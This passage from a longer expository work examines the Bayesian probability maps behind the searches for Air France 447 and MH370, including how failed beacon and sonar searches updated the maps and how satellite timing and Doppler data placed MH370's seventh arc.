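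The junior minister for transport, Dominique Bussereau, then asked the BEA to prepare another search period, with help from Airbus and Air France. BEA's *Opérations des recherches en mer* (2017) adds that the American equipment had to leave for a military operation and that one Remus was due on a scientific expedition. The remaining equipment, Seabed Worker and two Remus vehicles, was to search an area north-west of the last known position, then go back over some very uneven ground, and finally search the northern part of the rectangle.

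By 24 May the two periods together had covered nearly 6,300 square kilometres. *In Search of Air France Flight 447* (Stone, 2011) reports that the Remus tracks overlapped enough to cover almost all of their area twice, and the BEA had high confidence in the result. That confidence was justified, since the wreck lay outside the areas searched.

### A false contact in May 2010

From 30 June 2009, Emeraude recorded some of what its sonar picked up. On 6 May 2010, the French defence ministry announced that analysis of these recordings had produced positive results. The navy reported two sources of sound resembling a locator beacon's, both south-west of the aircraft's last known position. According to GeoGarage's blog post *BEA yet to confirm possible refinement* (May 2010), this would reduce the search area from 1,500 square kilometres to between 3 and 5.

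The BEA interrupted its plan and sent Seabed Worker there. From 7 to 12 May the ship searched about 300 square kilometres and found nothing; the wreck was 40 nautical miles from that area. Meanwhile, the navy had disproved its original detections and made new ones from the same recordings. By a meeting in Toulon on 21 May, it had ruled out all but one, a long set of sounds. The BEA and its acoustics experts did not have much confidence in that detection. The BEA had access to the navy's results but never to the raw recordings.

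As with the bent metal near Scorpion, the right weight for this contact depended on how often such a signal would appear without a beacon nearby, and nobody had a good estimate of that. Noise may have contaminated the recordings, and some dolphins and whales make sounds in the same frequency band. Still, sending the ship was reasonable, because it took six of the 22 days in the second period and a real detection would have saved far more time. The diversion also doesn't explain why the search failed to find the aircraft, since none of the areas planned for May appears to have included the wreck.

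### What the investigators believed in mid-2010

By June 2010, sonar had covered about 7,500 square kilometres, less than half the area of the circle. The wreck lay at a site near the centre that searchers had examined only with hydrophones.

The BEA's decisions show that it believed the listening had cleared this area, though its account does not say so. It had rated the listening on the assumption that the beacons worked, and it searched next in a row where the ships had not listened. It still searched the drift group's rectangle with sonar, even though the rectangle overlapped the zone assigned to the tugs. The drift calculations gave a reason to look again in the north-west but not in the centre, so the listening's very good rating in the centre went unchallenged.

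After the third search failed, the BEA reassessed how much it trusted each piece of equipment and considered that the beacons might not have worked. In July 2010 it asked Stone and colleagues for a new probability map.

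## 2010–2011: the recalculated map and the discovery of Air France 447

Stone did the new analysis with two colleagues at Metron, a consulting firm in Virginia, and Johan Strumpfer, a South African consultant. The BEA had asked Metron in July 2009 to help prepare the first sonar search, and the 2010 analysis modified probability distributions from that year, as Stone and colleagues explain in their conference paper. The analysts now had to account for every failed search since the crash, but the BEA did not ask them where to send the ships.

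### A circle, nine accidents and a drift calculation

Stone and colleagues built the prior map from three scenarios. After discussions with the BEA's analysts, they gave 35% of the weight to an even spread over the 40-mile circle, 35% to a distribution based on earlier accidents, and 30% to a drift calculation.

The even spread assumes only a limit on how far the aircraft could have flown. For the accident scenario, Stone and colleagues used the record of the nine loss-of-control accidents to build a bell-shaped probability distribution centred on the last known position, with a standard deviation of 8 nautical miles in every direction. About 96% of the probability lies within 20 nautical miles of the centre, the greatest distance in that record, and this area makes up a quarter of the circle.

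Metron's hill of probability is wider than the nine accidents alone would suggest. Its median distance is 9.4 nautical miles, whereas Koester (2016), a study of how far missing aircraft crash from their last radar contact, gives a median of 4.3 for the nine accidents. The extra width seems sensible because nine accidents are few, and their distances are measured from the point where each emergency began, which nobody knew exactly for Air France 447.

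For the drift scenario, the analysts took the places where ships had recovered bodies between 6 and 10 June 2009, drew 16,000 starting points for each group of bodies, and traced each point's drift back in one-hour steps. At each step the program subtracted the current and the push of the wind, which was based on experiments with a floating dummy. They left out pieces of the aircraft because they had no good figures for how the wind moves those.

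The program also added random errors to the currents, with a standard deviation of 0.22 knots. Each error had a correlation of only 0.5 with the error an hour earlier, so the errors mostly cancelled out. Over five days they scatter a point by about 8 kilometres in each direction, while Ollitrault and colleagues estimated the real error of the best reconstruction at about 25 kilometres. The simulated points still spread far beyond the circle, so differences in the currents from place to place must have added to the scatter. But the analysts protected themselves against bad current data mainly by giving the whole scenario a low weight.

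Stone and colleagues later thought that they should have treated the drift as a likelihood instead of mixing a drift map into the prior. For each possible crash site, they would have estimated the probability that the bodies would end up where the ships found them, and multiplied the rest of the prior by it. Suppose that the circle and the accident record put 70% of the probability in the centre and 30% in the north-west, and that the positions of the bodies are three times as likely if the crash was in the north-west. Mixing in the drift map at a weight of 30% lowers the centre's probability to 57%, while multiplying lowers it to 44%.

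Multiplication is correct if the analyst trusts the factor of three. Here the factor would have depended on currents that nobody had measured in the first two days. The drift group's currents pointed away from the wreck, so the cruder method probably did less harm.

### A discount for the surface search

The first update accounted for the failure of aircraft and ships to find any debris for almost six days. For each point on the prior map, the program calculated how close every search aircraft had come, on each leg of its flight, to debris drifting from there. Coast Guard tables gave the chance of spotting a four-man raft at that distance in the conditions at the time. The raft stood in for the aircraft's galley, which is about the same size and was among the first debris that searchers found. The analysts multiplied the chances of a miss on each leg to get q, the chance that the whole search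 would miss debris from that crash site.

They did not believe the result. If their assumptions were right, nearly six days without a find was too unlikely, so they suspected that something unknown had spoiled the search. They judged that it had been useless for most of the six days with probability 0.7, and had worked as calculated with probability 0.3:

chance of a miss = 0.7 + 0.3 × q

The discount allows for mistakes that would affect every flight leg at once, such as a wrong estimate of the currents or of how visible the debris was. The multiplication that produced q ignores these, because it treats each leg as a separate chance to see something. Under the discounted formula, a place keeps at least 70% of its weight however often aircraft flew over it. If aircraft had searched half the map with q at 0.1 and left the other half alone, the probability for the searched half would fall from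 50% to 9% with q taken at face value, but only to 42% with the discount.

The discount has a small flaw. The analysts chose 0.7 partly because the search had failed, and the update formula then counts that failure again. Stone's 2011 magazine article describes a different procedure, in which the prior for the underwater searches combined 30% of the map updated for the surface search with 70% of a map based only on the circle and the accident record. Averaging finished maps is closer to the right method when the weights already reflect the failure. In the half-searched example, keeping 70% of the original map would leave the searched half at 38%. The 2011 version also reduces the total weight of the drift calculation to about 9%, because drift made up about 30% of the updated map, which itself has a weight of only 30%. The two accounts describe the same work but would give noticeably different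 maps in the north-west.

### A discount for dead beacons

The second update accounted for the ships that had listened for the locator beacons. Stone and colleagues calculated that a towed hydrophone had a probability of at least 0.9 of hearing a working beacon if it passed within 1,730 metres to either side. Tests at sea had shown that the hydrophones worked but could not show whether the beacons had survived the crash, so the analysts assumed that each beacon had a 0.8 probability of surviving.

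If the two beacons survive or fail independently, both work with probability 0.64 and exactly one works with probability 0.32. The chance of hearing at least one is then

0.64 × 0.99 + 0.32 × 0.9 = 0.92

If the impact either destroys both beacons or spares both, the detection probability is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The analysts could not tell whether this assumption or independence was better, because that depended on how close together the beacons were mounted. They gave independence a weight of 0.25 and the both-or-neither assumption 0.75, which makes the overall detection probability 0.77.

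A second beacon helps only if it can survive a crash that destroys the first. The probability that both beacons were dead is 0.04 if they failed independently and 0.2 if they always survived or failed together. Averaging these with the same weights as before gives 0.16. A listening ship that passed within range of the wreck had a 23% chance of missing it, with 16 points from dead beacons and 7 from working beacons that nobody heard.

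Repeated passes reduce only the smaller of those two parts. The probability that two passes within range both miss is about 0.17, because dead beacons stay silent on the second pass too. The published descriptions leave some doubt about how the calculation handled this. In the 2014 paper, the analysts multiply a point's weight by 0.23 for each path that came within range, which would give 0.05 for two paths. In Stone's 2017 lecture, the program applies the 0.23 once to the whole area the ships had listened to, which is close to correct. The difference would have mattered at the wreck, which was within range of two neighbouring lines. Going by the distances the BEA worked out afterwards, it lay between them, roughly 1,050 metres to the side of one and 1,600 metres to the side of the other.

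The sources also disagree about where the 0.8 came from. The 2014 paper attributes it to survival data from previous crashes, and the conference paper to the condition of the recovered wreckage and conversations with the BEA. Stone's magazine article, the most candid of the three, says that the BEA's data showed the beacons were highly reliable and very unlikely to both fail, and that the analysts allowed for failure "in spite of this evidence". The figure seems to have been mostly judgement.

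### Two maps for the BEA

The last two updates accounted for the sonar searches of August 2009 and of April and May 2010. In both, Stone and colleagues assumed a detection probability of 0.9 in the areas covered. In their conference paper and magazine article, they make exceptions for some ridges that were poorly suited to sonar.

They had good evidence for this figure. In 2009 the sonar had picked up objects as small as oil drums on the seabed, and in 2010 the crews detected numerous small articles, so the search should have been able to detect an airliner's debris field. Nobody could check the beacon search this way, because the seabed held no other beacon of the same kind that had been through a crash.

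Stone, Keller and colleagues (2011) gave the BEA two maps on 20 January in *Search Analysis for the Location of the AF447 Underwater Wreckage*. The main map combined all four updates. Because the analysts doubted that the beacons had worked, they also drew an alternative map assuming both had failed, which amounts to removing the beacon search from the calculation. The area near the centre of the circle had a high probability on both maps and stood out more on the alternative one.

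It is hard to establish which map the searchers used. Stone and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the BEA planned the 2011 search with the main map. But the BEA's account reproduces the map that assumes dead beacons, and Stone said in a 2017 lecture that the search began in a high-probability area of that map. He also labelled the main map as assuming that the beacons worked, although the 0.77 in it allows for their failure.

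### Position and beacons in one calculation

Anyone using two maps has to decide how much to believe each. Stone and colleagues wrote in 2014 that they should have calculated the wreck's position and the beacons' condition together, and Stone repeated the criticism in 2017. This joint calculation takes only a few lines on a simplified map.

Suppose that half of the prior probability lies in the area the listening ships swept and half lies elsewhere. Both beacons are dead with probability 0.16, wherever the aircraft crashed. If at least one works, a ship passing within range misses it with probability 0.083 (the 7 points from above divided by 0.84). After the beacon search fails, a sonar with a detection probability of 0.9 covers 60% of the unswept half and finds nothing, which cuts the weight of that half by 54%.

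| | Before any search | After the beacon search fails | After the sonar search fails too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swept area, both beacons dead | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Swept area, at least one working | 0.420 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Elsewhere, both beacons dead | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.037 |
| Elsewhere, at least one working | 0.420 | 0.420 | 0.193 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.615 | 0.345 |
| Chance that both beacons are dead | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
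| Share of probability in the swept area | 50% | 19% | 33% |

The silence in June 2009 had two main explanations: both beacons were dead, or the wreck was out of earshot. The sonar search covered much of the ground that was out of earshot and found no wreck. This made the second explanation less likely and more than doubled the chance that both beacons were dead, although nobody had examined a beacon.

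The swept area ends with 33% of the probability. If the analysts had given the beacon search a flat 0.9 probability of detection, as they did the sonar search, it would have ended with 18%. If they had known that the beacons were dead, it would have ended with 68%.

The joint calculation also shows that the main map was better than its makers thought. Adding the rows for dead and working beacons in the swept area gives the same weight as multiplying 0.5 by 0.23, the chance of a miss used in the main map. The joint model would therefore have reproduced the main map, as long as the beacons' survival did not depend on where the aircraft crashed. The analysts lacked an updated probability that the beacons were dead. They drew the alternative map because the main one did not seem to reflect their doubts. If so, they did not really believe the starting probability of 0.16 and should have raised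 it. With a starting probability of 0.3, the swept area would have ended with 44%.

### The discovery on 3 April 2011

The BEA's new plan was a systematic sonar search that started from the centre of the circle. It skipped areas that sonar had already covered, but not areas that only the listening ships had covered.

The search ship, Alucia, reached the area on 25 March 2011 with the three Remus 6000 submersibles used in the 2010 search. Its deck had room for only two of them, so the crew staggered the missions to keep at least one vehicle searching at all times. Engineers had improved the software so that the vehicles could follow steeper slopes.

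On 2 April the sonar data from the eighteenth mission showed a cluster of echoes over an area of about 600 by 200 metres. The team sent a vehicle back to photograph it, and on 3 April the photographs showed an engine, a piece of wing and landing gear. The wreck lay at a depth of about 3,900 metres on a flat plain surrounded by rough ground, 6.5 nautical miles north-north-east of the last known position. At that distance, the bell-shaped distribution based on the nine accidents gives about nine times as much probability per square mile as the uniform distribution.

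By 9 April the vehicles had covered about 1,250 square kilometres, including the ground they went over to map the debris. The BEA estimates that this phase cost 4 million euros, a third of the cost of the 2010 search.

A second ship then arrived with a remotely operated vehicle to recover the flight recorders. After searches of the most promising spots failed, the vehicle's operators covered the debris field in parallel lines five metres apart. They found the data recorder's memory unit on 1 May and the cockpit voice recorder the next day, and investigators could read both.

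The discovery raised questions because the wreck lay so close to the aircraft's last reported position, according to an answer to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. The BEA responded on 16 May by publishing a summary of all the searches. FlightGlobal (2011), an aviation news site, reported that the BEA also wanted to know whether it had missed a chance to find the aircraft during the 31 days of listening.

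### Were the beacons dead?

The voice recorder still had its beacon. The data recorder's memory unit had come away from its chassis, and nobody found that recorder's beacon. BEA investigators tested the surviving beacon with a new battery. Stone and colleagues report that it produced no signal, and they conclude that the crash damaged both beacons.

The BEA draws a weaker conclusion from the same test. It attributes the damage on the beacon's body to the impact and describes the signal as "not nominal", meaning that the beacon was not transmitting as designed. But it calls the test inconclusive, because more than two years had passed and nobody could tell what state either beacon had been in just after the accident. In a paper for the International Society of Air Safety Investigators (ISASI), the BEA says the test gave no tangible evidence, and that some of the damage may have been chemical,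 which two years in seawater could have caused.

The discovery itself is stronger evidence of dead beacons than the test is. In the joint calculation, the swept area held a weight of 0.080 with dead beacons and 0.035 with at least one working. Finding the wreck there rules out the other two rows and raises the chance that both beacons were dead from 0.34 to 0.70. If the test result was twice as likely for beacons that had been dead from the start as for beacons that had worked in June 2009, it would raise that chance to 0.82. If two years on the seabed would have ruined any beacon, the test leaves the chance at 0.70.

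That leaves a real possibility that a beacon was working and the ships missed it. The BEA estimates that the hydrophone was about 2,200 metres deep when it passed the wreck, some 1,700 metres above the seabed. The crew normally aimed for about 1,000 metres above the seabed. Nobody had measured the background noise at the site at the beacons' frequency, and the sensitivity of the Navy's hydrophones is classified, so the BEA could predict only an average range. Metron's 0.9 also came from a calculation rather than trials in those waters. If the chance of hearing a working beacon there had been 0.5 on every pass, the two passes would have been much weaker evidence, and the discovery would point less clearly to dead beacons.

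Without a recording, nobody can go back and check. The BEA has since recommended that search systems record the raw sound.

### Did the new map find the wreck?

Metron says on its web page *Finding the Lost Flight* that its map "guided searchers to the location of the wreckage". The page also quotes the BEA's director, Jean-Paul Troadec, who said soon after the find that the study had indicated a strong possibility of finding the wreckage near the centre of the circle.

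Stone and colleagues make the stronger claim that up to a year was lost in 2010. We can test it by drawing the map a Bayesian planner might have had early that year. Suppose the planner used Metron's three weights but spread the drift scenario's 30% evenly over the drift group's 3,000-square-kilometre rectangle. The figures below give the probability per 100 square kilometres, before the map is rescaled to sum to 1. They leave out the surface search and the ships' earlier listening in part of the rectangle.

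| Place | Beacon search given no credit | Credited with 0.77 | Credited with 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wreck site, 6.5 nautical miles from the centre | 2.0% | 0.47% | 0.20% |
| Drift group's rectangle, before sonar | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Drift group's rectangle, after sonar finds nothing | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Unsearched sea, 25 nautical miles from the centre | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.22% |

A planner who ignored the beacon search would have started near the centre. One who gave it a credit of 0.77 would have searched the rectangle first, as the BEA did, and then gone back to the centre, where the probability was about twice that of the unsearched sea farther out. The ships covered about twice the area of the rectangle in 2010, so under this plan they might have reached the wreck by the end of May. With a credit of 0.9, the centre would have been no better a place to search than anywhere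 else in the circle.

So the claim of a lost year holds up only if the planner already doubted the beacons in early 2010, when there was less reason to. In the simplified joint calculation, the failed 2010 sonar search raised the probability that the beacons were dead from 0.26 to 0.34, so part of the case for returning to the centre came from that failure. The BEA had also been in contact with Metron since 2009, so it is hard to blame the delay on ignorance of the method.

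Alan Welsh, a statistician at the Australian National University, raises a similar objection in *Discussion* (Welsh 2014), a comment printed with the 2014 paper. He agrees that a Bayesian analysis suited the problem and admires its care. But the earlier searches also used assumptions and information, and he thinks differences in those may matter more than differences in technique. If the searchers had believed that the listening had cleared the centre and had built this into the prior, they would not have found the wreck. He concludes that the credit belongs to the people who used the Bayesian method.

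He also points out that a Bayesian analysis reflects only the uncertainties that the analysts include. Stone and colleagues, for example, treated the scenario weights as fixed, along with the figure that controls how quickly errors in the currents change. The 0.8 probability of beacon survival is an even better example, because so much depended on it.

The BEA might have found the wreck without the map, because its plan would eventually have covered the site. About 10,000 square kilometres of the circle remained unsearched by sonar. The BEA expected each submersible to cover about 100 square kilometres a day, so three of them could have searched the rest in any order in roughly a month, if all went well and the money lasted. Starting at the centre shortened the search to eight days.

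The BEA could have had the idea of starting at the centre without Metron. It had worked with its Russian counterpart on the record of the nine accidents, which gives the centre its high prior. The BEA says that its own review of the earlier phases, "reinforced by the findings of the METRON study", helped to define the strategy. This suggests that the map supported a decision the BEA was already inclined to make, though after two years of looking in the wrong places, the BEA had some reason to present it that way.

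According to FlightGlobal, Metron also recommended investigating unexamined, debris-like sonar targets from the earlier searches. Checking them first would have used up ship time without finding the aircraft, because the wreck lay in an area no sonar had covered. The advice was still reasonable given what was known at the time.

The map probably saved weeks, but it mattered less than the decision to stop trusting the beacon search, which the BEA and Metron both made in the second half of 2010. They could not have reached that decision from Bayes' rule alone, because its result depends on the starting probability that analysts choose. The analysts started with a 16% chance that both beacons were dead, and the two failed searches raised it to 34%. Had they followed the BEA's reliability data and started from 1%, the same searches would have raised it to only about 3%, and the swept area would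 have ended with 17% of the probability instead of 33%.

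## 2014–2015: building the MH370 map from satellite signals

Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 (MH370), a Boeing 777 with 239 people aboard, took off from Kuala Lumpur for Beijing at 16:42 UTC on 7 March 2014. It stayed in the air for more than seven hours after its last position report, whereas Air France 447 had reported its position less than five minutes before it crashed. Analysts had to build the probability map for MH370 from the timing and frequency of a few automatic satellite messages, none of which contained a position.

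### What the records held

*Bayesian Methods in the Search for MH370* (2016) describes how Davey, Gordon and colleagues made the map for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, a government research agency. The crew's last recorded radio call was at 17:19. Two minutes later the aircraft's transponder, which answers air traffic control radar, stopped responding. Malaysian military radar showed the aircraft turning back across the Malay Peninsula and then flying northwest up the Strait of Malacca, until the last radar contact at 18:22.

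The aircraft's satellite terminal had also stopped working for a time. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which defined the underwater search area, reported in its update *MH370* (2015) that the terminal did not answer a query at 18:03 but was working again by 18:25 and then logged on to the network. Whenever a ground station in Perth had heard nothing from the aircraft for an hour, it sent a query, which the terminal answered automatically. Two telephone calls from the ground also reached the terminal, but nobody picked up.

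| Time (UTC) | Event | Usable timing | Usable frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:25 | Aircraft logs on | Yes | No |
| 18:28 | Aircraft requests access | Yes | Yes |
| 18:39 | Unanswered telephone call | No | Yes |
| 19:41, 20:41, 21:41, 22:41 | Automatic replies | Yes | Yes |
| 23:15 | Unanswered telephone call | No | Yes |
| 00:11 | Automatic reply | Yes | Yes |
| 00:19 | Aircraft logs on again | Yes | No |

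The terminal did not reply to the next query, at 01:15. According to the investigators, the terminal logged on at 00:19 because it had restarted on power from the auxiliary generator after the aircraft ran out of fuel and the engines stopped.

Davey and colleagues write that the ground station had begun logging these timing and frequency measurements after the loss of Air France 447, to help locate aircraft. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Operational Search for MH370* (2017) says that such data "were never intended to be used to track an aircraft". Both may be right, since helping to narrow down where an aircraft might be is different from tracking it.

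### Distance from the time delay

The satellite, Inmarsat-3F1, sits above the equator at 64.5° east and relays messages between aircraft and Perth. The ground station gives each aircraft a time slot that allows for the delay to a point directly beneath the satellite. A reply from farther away arrives late, and the extra delay is the burst timing offset. The whole trip takes

delay = (2 / c) × (distance from Perth to satellite + distance from satellite to aircraft)

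plus a fixed processing time, where c is the speed of light. Analysts knew the first distance. They worked out the processing time from messages that the terminal had sent when the aircraft's position was known, mostly on its previous flight and before this one took off. That leaves the distance from the satellite to the aircraft. All the points on the Earth at that distance form a circle centred beneath the satellite, and the part of the circle that the aircraft could have reached is an arc.

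In the records of the aircraft's previous 20 flights, the typical timing error (one standard deviation) was 29 microseconds. A radio signal travels 8.7 kilometres in that time, but the measurement covers a round trip, so the error in the distance between satellite and aircraft is about 4.3 kilometres. Over the southern Indian Ocean, where the satellite is some 40 degrees above the horizon, this moves the arc by about 5.6 kilometres on the sea surface.

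The arc at 00:19 is less exact. The terminal sent two messages eight seconds apart as it logged on, and Davey and colleagues assigned them errors of 63 and 43 microseconds, or about 9 and 6 kilometres of range. The second also needed a large correction, because some log-on messages have timing offsets that are wrong by a multiple of about 7,820 microseconds, for reasons nobody has fully explained. Using the wrong multiple would put the aircraft more than 1,100 kilometres nearer or farther, so comparing the result with the first message would have revealed the mistake.

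The line from 00:19 is called the seventh arc because the log-on was the seventh such exchange after radar contact ended. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *First Principles Review* calls it "the key datum" of the search. The timing alone does not show where along the arc the aircraft was.

### The choice between north and south

A radio signal's frequency shifts when the transmitter or receiver moves (the Doppler effect). The aircraft's terminal corrected for the aircraft's movement before transmitting, but the correction assumed that the satellite was stationary and that the aircraft was neither climbing nor descending. The satellite was moving slightly, so a small shift remained that depended on the aircraft's speed and direction. This shift, plus small errors in the equipment, is the burst frequency offset.

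On the previous flights, the error in this measurement had a standard deviation of about 4.3 hertz. Davey and colleagues allowed 7 hertz because part of the error drifted unpredictably during a flight. They also treated the starting value of that drifting part as unknown, with a standard deviation of 25 hertz. Even without that allowance, a single measurement gives the aircraft's speed only to within about 50 knots and its direction to within about 40 degrees.

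The satellite's movement made it possible to choose between north and south. If the satellite had been still over the equator, a flight to the north and its mirror image to the south would have produced the same measurements. When Davey and colleagues used only the timing of the signals, their simulated flights formed two groups, one heading towards Asia and the other into the southern Indian Ocean. The signal's frequency at 18:28 matched an aircraft still flying northwest. At 18:39, during the first telephone call, it matched only southerly directions, and the values predicted for northerly ones were more than ten standard deviations from the measured value. The aircraft therefore seems to have turned south between those two times.

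If the errors followed a bell curve, a gap of ten standard deviations would make the northern route practically impossible. The real odds are less extreme, because some readings from the earlier flights differed by more than 30 hertz from others taken at about the same time. But the call produced a cluster of consistent readings, which makes a stray value unlikely. The calculation also assumes that a turn changed the frequency, but a descent would change it too, because the terminal's correction ignores vertical speed. Part of the aircraft's wing washed up on Réunion, in the western Indian Ocean, in July 2015, which independently supports the southern route.

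### Search areas in March and April 2014

Australia took charge of the southern search on 17 March. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *MH370* (2014), the June report that defined the underwater search area, describes how the search areas changed. The first area covered 600,000 square kilometres and lay about 2,500 kilometres from Perth. Ships and aircraft began looking for debris there on 18 March, ten days after the crash.

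On 27 March the international investigation team in Malaysia became more confident in the high speeds that radar had recorded there. A faster aircraft burns more fuel and covers less distance, so the team moved the most probable crash site northeast along the arc. On 1 April it tried paths that started farther northwest of Sumatra, and the site moved northeast again. The new starting point for the search was where several candidate paths met and an established air route crossed the arc.

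The team moved the probable crash site in those two weeks because it had changed its assumptions about speed and the position of the turn, not because new signals had arrived. Searchers had recovered no debris from the aircraft by the time the surface search ended on 28 April.

### Sounds taken for the locator beacons

MH370's flight recorders carried locator beacons with the same pulse and battery life as Air France 447's, which meant the batteries might run out at any time after about 7 April. Search ships with listening equipment were in or near the area by 2 April, so planners chose a zone small enough for the Australian ship Ocean Shield to cover with a towed hydrophone before the batteries ran out.

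The British ship HMS Echo reported a possible beacon on 2 April. Its crew had retuned a sonar built for another purpose, and tests the next day showed that the ship's own equipment had produced the signal. On 4 April the crew of the Chinese ship Haixun 01 heard pulses that matched a beacon's frequency and rhythm, and on 5 April a much weaker signal about 3 kilometres to the west.

The Chinese crew were listening from a rescue boat with a detector whose practical range was 2,000 metres, but the seabed was about 4,500 metres below them. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau says someone might hear a beacon at 4,500 metres in favourable conditions, but it plans searches assuming a range of about 1 kilometre. The detections were therefore weak evidence even before anybody searched the seabed.

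Ocean Shield also picked up sounds, and an uncrewed underwater vehicle searched the surrounding seabed with sonar. That search ended on 28 May 2014 without finding wreckage. According to the Associated Press' *Searchers say missing Malaysian jet not in most likely crash zone* (2015), a US Navy spokesman the next day dismissed as "speculative and premature" an American expert's reported view that the sounds had not come from the aircraft's recorders.

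By then the failed sonar search mattered more than the source of the sounds. Suppose the sounds had given the area around them a 60% chance of containing the wreck. If the sonar had a 90% chance of detecting a wreck there, finding nothing would have reduced the 60% to 13%. The June report placed the next search elsewhere.

The flight-path analysis of 1 April had already brought the ships to the area where they heard the false signals, but those signals kept the underwater vehicle there for weeks.

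### The starting areas of two searches

In June 2014 the ATSB chose a new priority area, 650 kilometres long and 93 kilometres wide. FlightGlobal quoted Warren Truss, the Australian minister responsible, as saying that attention was moving "further south along the arc". Aircraft had already looked for debris from this area between 28 March and 2 April, before the investigators moved the search northeast.

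Stone compares the starting areas in his 2017 lecture. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from his figures. The last column also uses the 100 square kilometres a day that the BEA expected each submersible to cover in the Air France search.

| Search area | Square kilometres | Relative to the Air France circle | Time for one submersible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447, 40-mile circle | 17,240 | 1 | 6 months |
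| MH370, priority area | 60,000 | 3.5 | 20 months |
| MH370, medium area | 240,000 | 14 | 6.6 years |
| MH370, wide area | 1,120,000 | 65 | 31 years |

Comparing the circle with the priority area understates how much harder the MH370 search was, because the circle covered everywhere Air France 447 could have reached, while the priority area was only the part of the arc that the analysts thought most likely. The wide area is a fairer comparison, and it is 65 times the size of the circle. In April 2015 Malaysia, Australia and China agreed to expand the underwater search to 120,000 square kilometres.

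### Simulating the flight

Davey and colleagues used weighted sample points, like the Air France analysts, but each of their points was a complete flight. For each one, their program went through these steps:

1. Draw a starting position and direction close to those recorded by radar at 18:01. The standard deviations were 0.5 nautical miles and 1 degree. The analysts did not use the position from 18:22 because the aircraft was then at the edge of the radar's range.
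2. Draw an average time between manoeuvres, from six minutes to ten hours, and use it to pick random times for turns and for changes of speed and altitude. A turn could be of any size up to 180 degrees in either direction.
3. Fly the aircraft forward to the time of the next signal, using weather-model estimates of the wind and temperature.
4. Calculate the timing and frequency offsets that this flight would have produced, and reduce its weight according to how far they differ from the recorded ones.

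The program repeated the last two steps until 00:19. The weight of a flight at the end is proportional to

Π exp(−½ × (difference / standard deviation)²)

where the product runs over all the usable measurements. A flight that misses one timing measurement by one standard deviation keeps 61% of its weight. At two standard deviations it keeps 14%, and at three 1%. Small misses at several signals multiply together.

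Almost all randomly simulated flights fit the satellite data badly. The program therefore split each promising flight into several copies, divided its weight among them, and let each copy continue differently. It randomly dropped most of the poorly fitting flights and raised the weights of the few it kept, so the total weights stayed correct on average.

The speeds ranged from Mach 0.73 to 0.84 (73% to 84% of the speed of sound), and the altitudes from 25,000 to 43,000 feet. Experts had advised the analysts that the aircraft would have had enough fuel to fly until 00:19 at these speeds.

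Each flight also had one of five autopilot modes. An autopilot can keep the nose pointing in a fixed direction, letting the wind push the aircraft sideways, or adjust the nose to keep a fixed direction over the ground. Either direction can be measured from true north or magnetic north, which gives four modes. In the fifth, the autopilot follows the shortest route to programmed waypoints. Over several hours, these modes can lead to very different paths. For example, the angle between magnetic and true north varies across the Indian Ocean, so an aircraft on a constant magnetic heading gradually turns.

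### Position along the arc

Without the satellite data, the prior spread the simulated flights in all directions from the starting point, and the eventual search area was in one of the least probable parts of the map. After the flights were weighted by the satellite data, most of the probability was on those that made one main turn to the south and then changed direction little, mostly at speeds near the top of the allowed range. In December, Occupational Health & Safety's *Australia More Confident of Finding MH370* (2015) reported the practical conclusion that the aircraft was probably in the southern part of the area that ships were already searching.

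The assumed speeds strongly affect the estimated position along the seventh arc. The arcs show how far the aircraft was from the satellite at each signal, and so how quickly it was moving away. To reach each arc on time, a slow aircraft had to fly almost directly away from the satellite, while a fast one had to fly at more of an angle, which took it farther south along the seventh arc. Davey and colleagues found that allowing only speeds above Mach 0.8 would shift the probability towards the southern end of the map.

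They tried many other changes, including leaving out each measurement in turn, but only changes to the range of speeds and the assumed end of the flight made a significant difference. In one test they ignored the radar and started from the aircraft's own report at about 17:00, before it turned back. The program still produced the same broad region, although some of the probability extended farther north.

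Once the frequency measurements had ruled out the northern route, they had surprisingly little effect on the estimated position along the arc. In June 2014 the Australian Transport Safety Bureau had warned that small variations in frequency could significantly change the calculated path. The later method is probably less sensitive to these variations because it treats the drifting error as unknown and estimates it. This is an improvement, since a few hertz of drift can no longer move the search area by itself.

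Davey and colleagues rely on the aircraft having flown without much manoeuvring. Their simulation allowed frequent turns, but an aircraft turning at random rarely crosses every arc at the right time. That argument is reasonable if there were few or no deliberate changes of course. But the signals were usually an hour apart, and an aircraft could have turned away and back between two of them without leaving much trace.

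### Tests on six ordinary flights

On an ordinary flight from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing on 6 March 2014, the MH370 aircraft made several short course changes before returning to its earlier direction. When Davey and colleagues applied their method to this flight, the most probable path could also miss such detours, because there was no signal between the turn away and the turn back.

The analysts tested the method on six flights with known positions, including that one. Four were earlier flights by the MH370 aircraft, and two were by other aircraft on the night MH370 disappeared. The flights lasted from about three to eight hours. To imitate the MH370 data, the analysts kept roughly one satellite message an hour. They made ten different selections from each flight, which gave 60 trials.

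To score a trial, Davey and colleagues started with the most probable places on the map and added less probable ones until the region included the aircraft's true position. They then measured how much of the map's probability that region held. It was no more than about 85% in all 60 trials, but with perfectly calibrated maps it should exceed 85% in about nine. They concluded that their maps were slightly too spread out, which they preferred to maps that were too narrow.

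The evidence for that caution is weaker than 60 trials would suggest, because the ten selections from each flight share the same route and winds. Davey and colleagues acknowledge that results within a flight are strongly correlated. If there were only six independent tests, a perfectly calibrated map would pass all of them 38% of the time (0.85 to the sixth power). The trials still make it unlikely that the method is badly overconfident on ordinary flights.

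The tests give less assurance about MH370, because none of the six crews had stopped talking to air traffic control and turned back. Partly for this reason, the simulation allowed for more manoeuvring than normal flights need, but no test could show whether it allowed for the right kind. They also left out take-off and landing, so they provide no information about how MH370 came down.

### Distance from the last signal to the crash

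The aircraft was still in the air when it sent the 00:19 signal. The arc's position is uncertain by only about 10 kilometres, so the uncertainty across the arc depends almost entirely on how far the aircraft flew after that signal, and in which direction. More satellite data of the same kind would have narrowed the search area along the arc but hardly changed its width across it.

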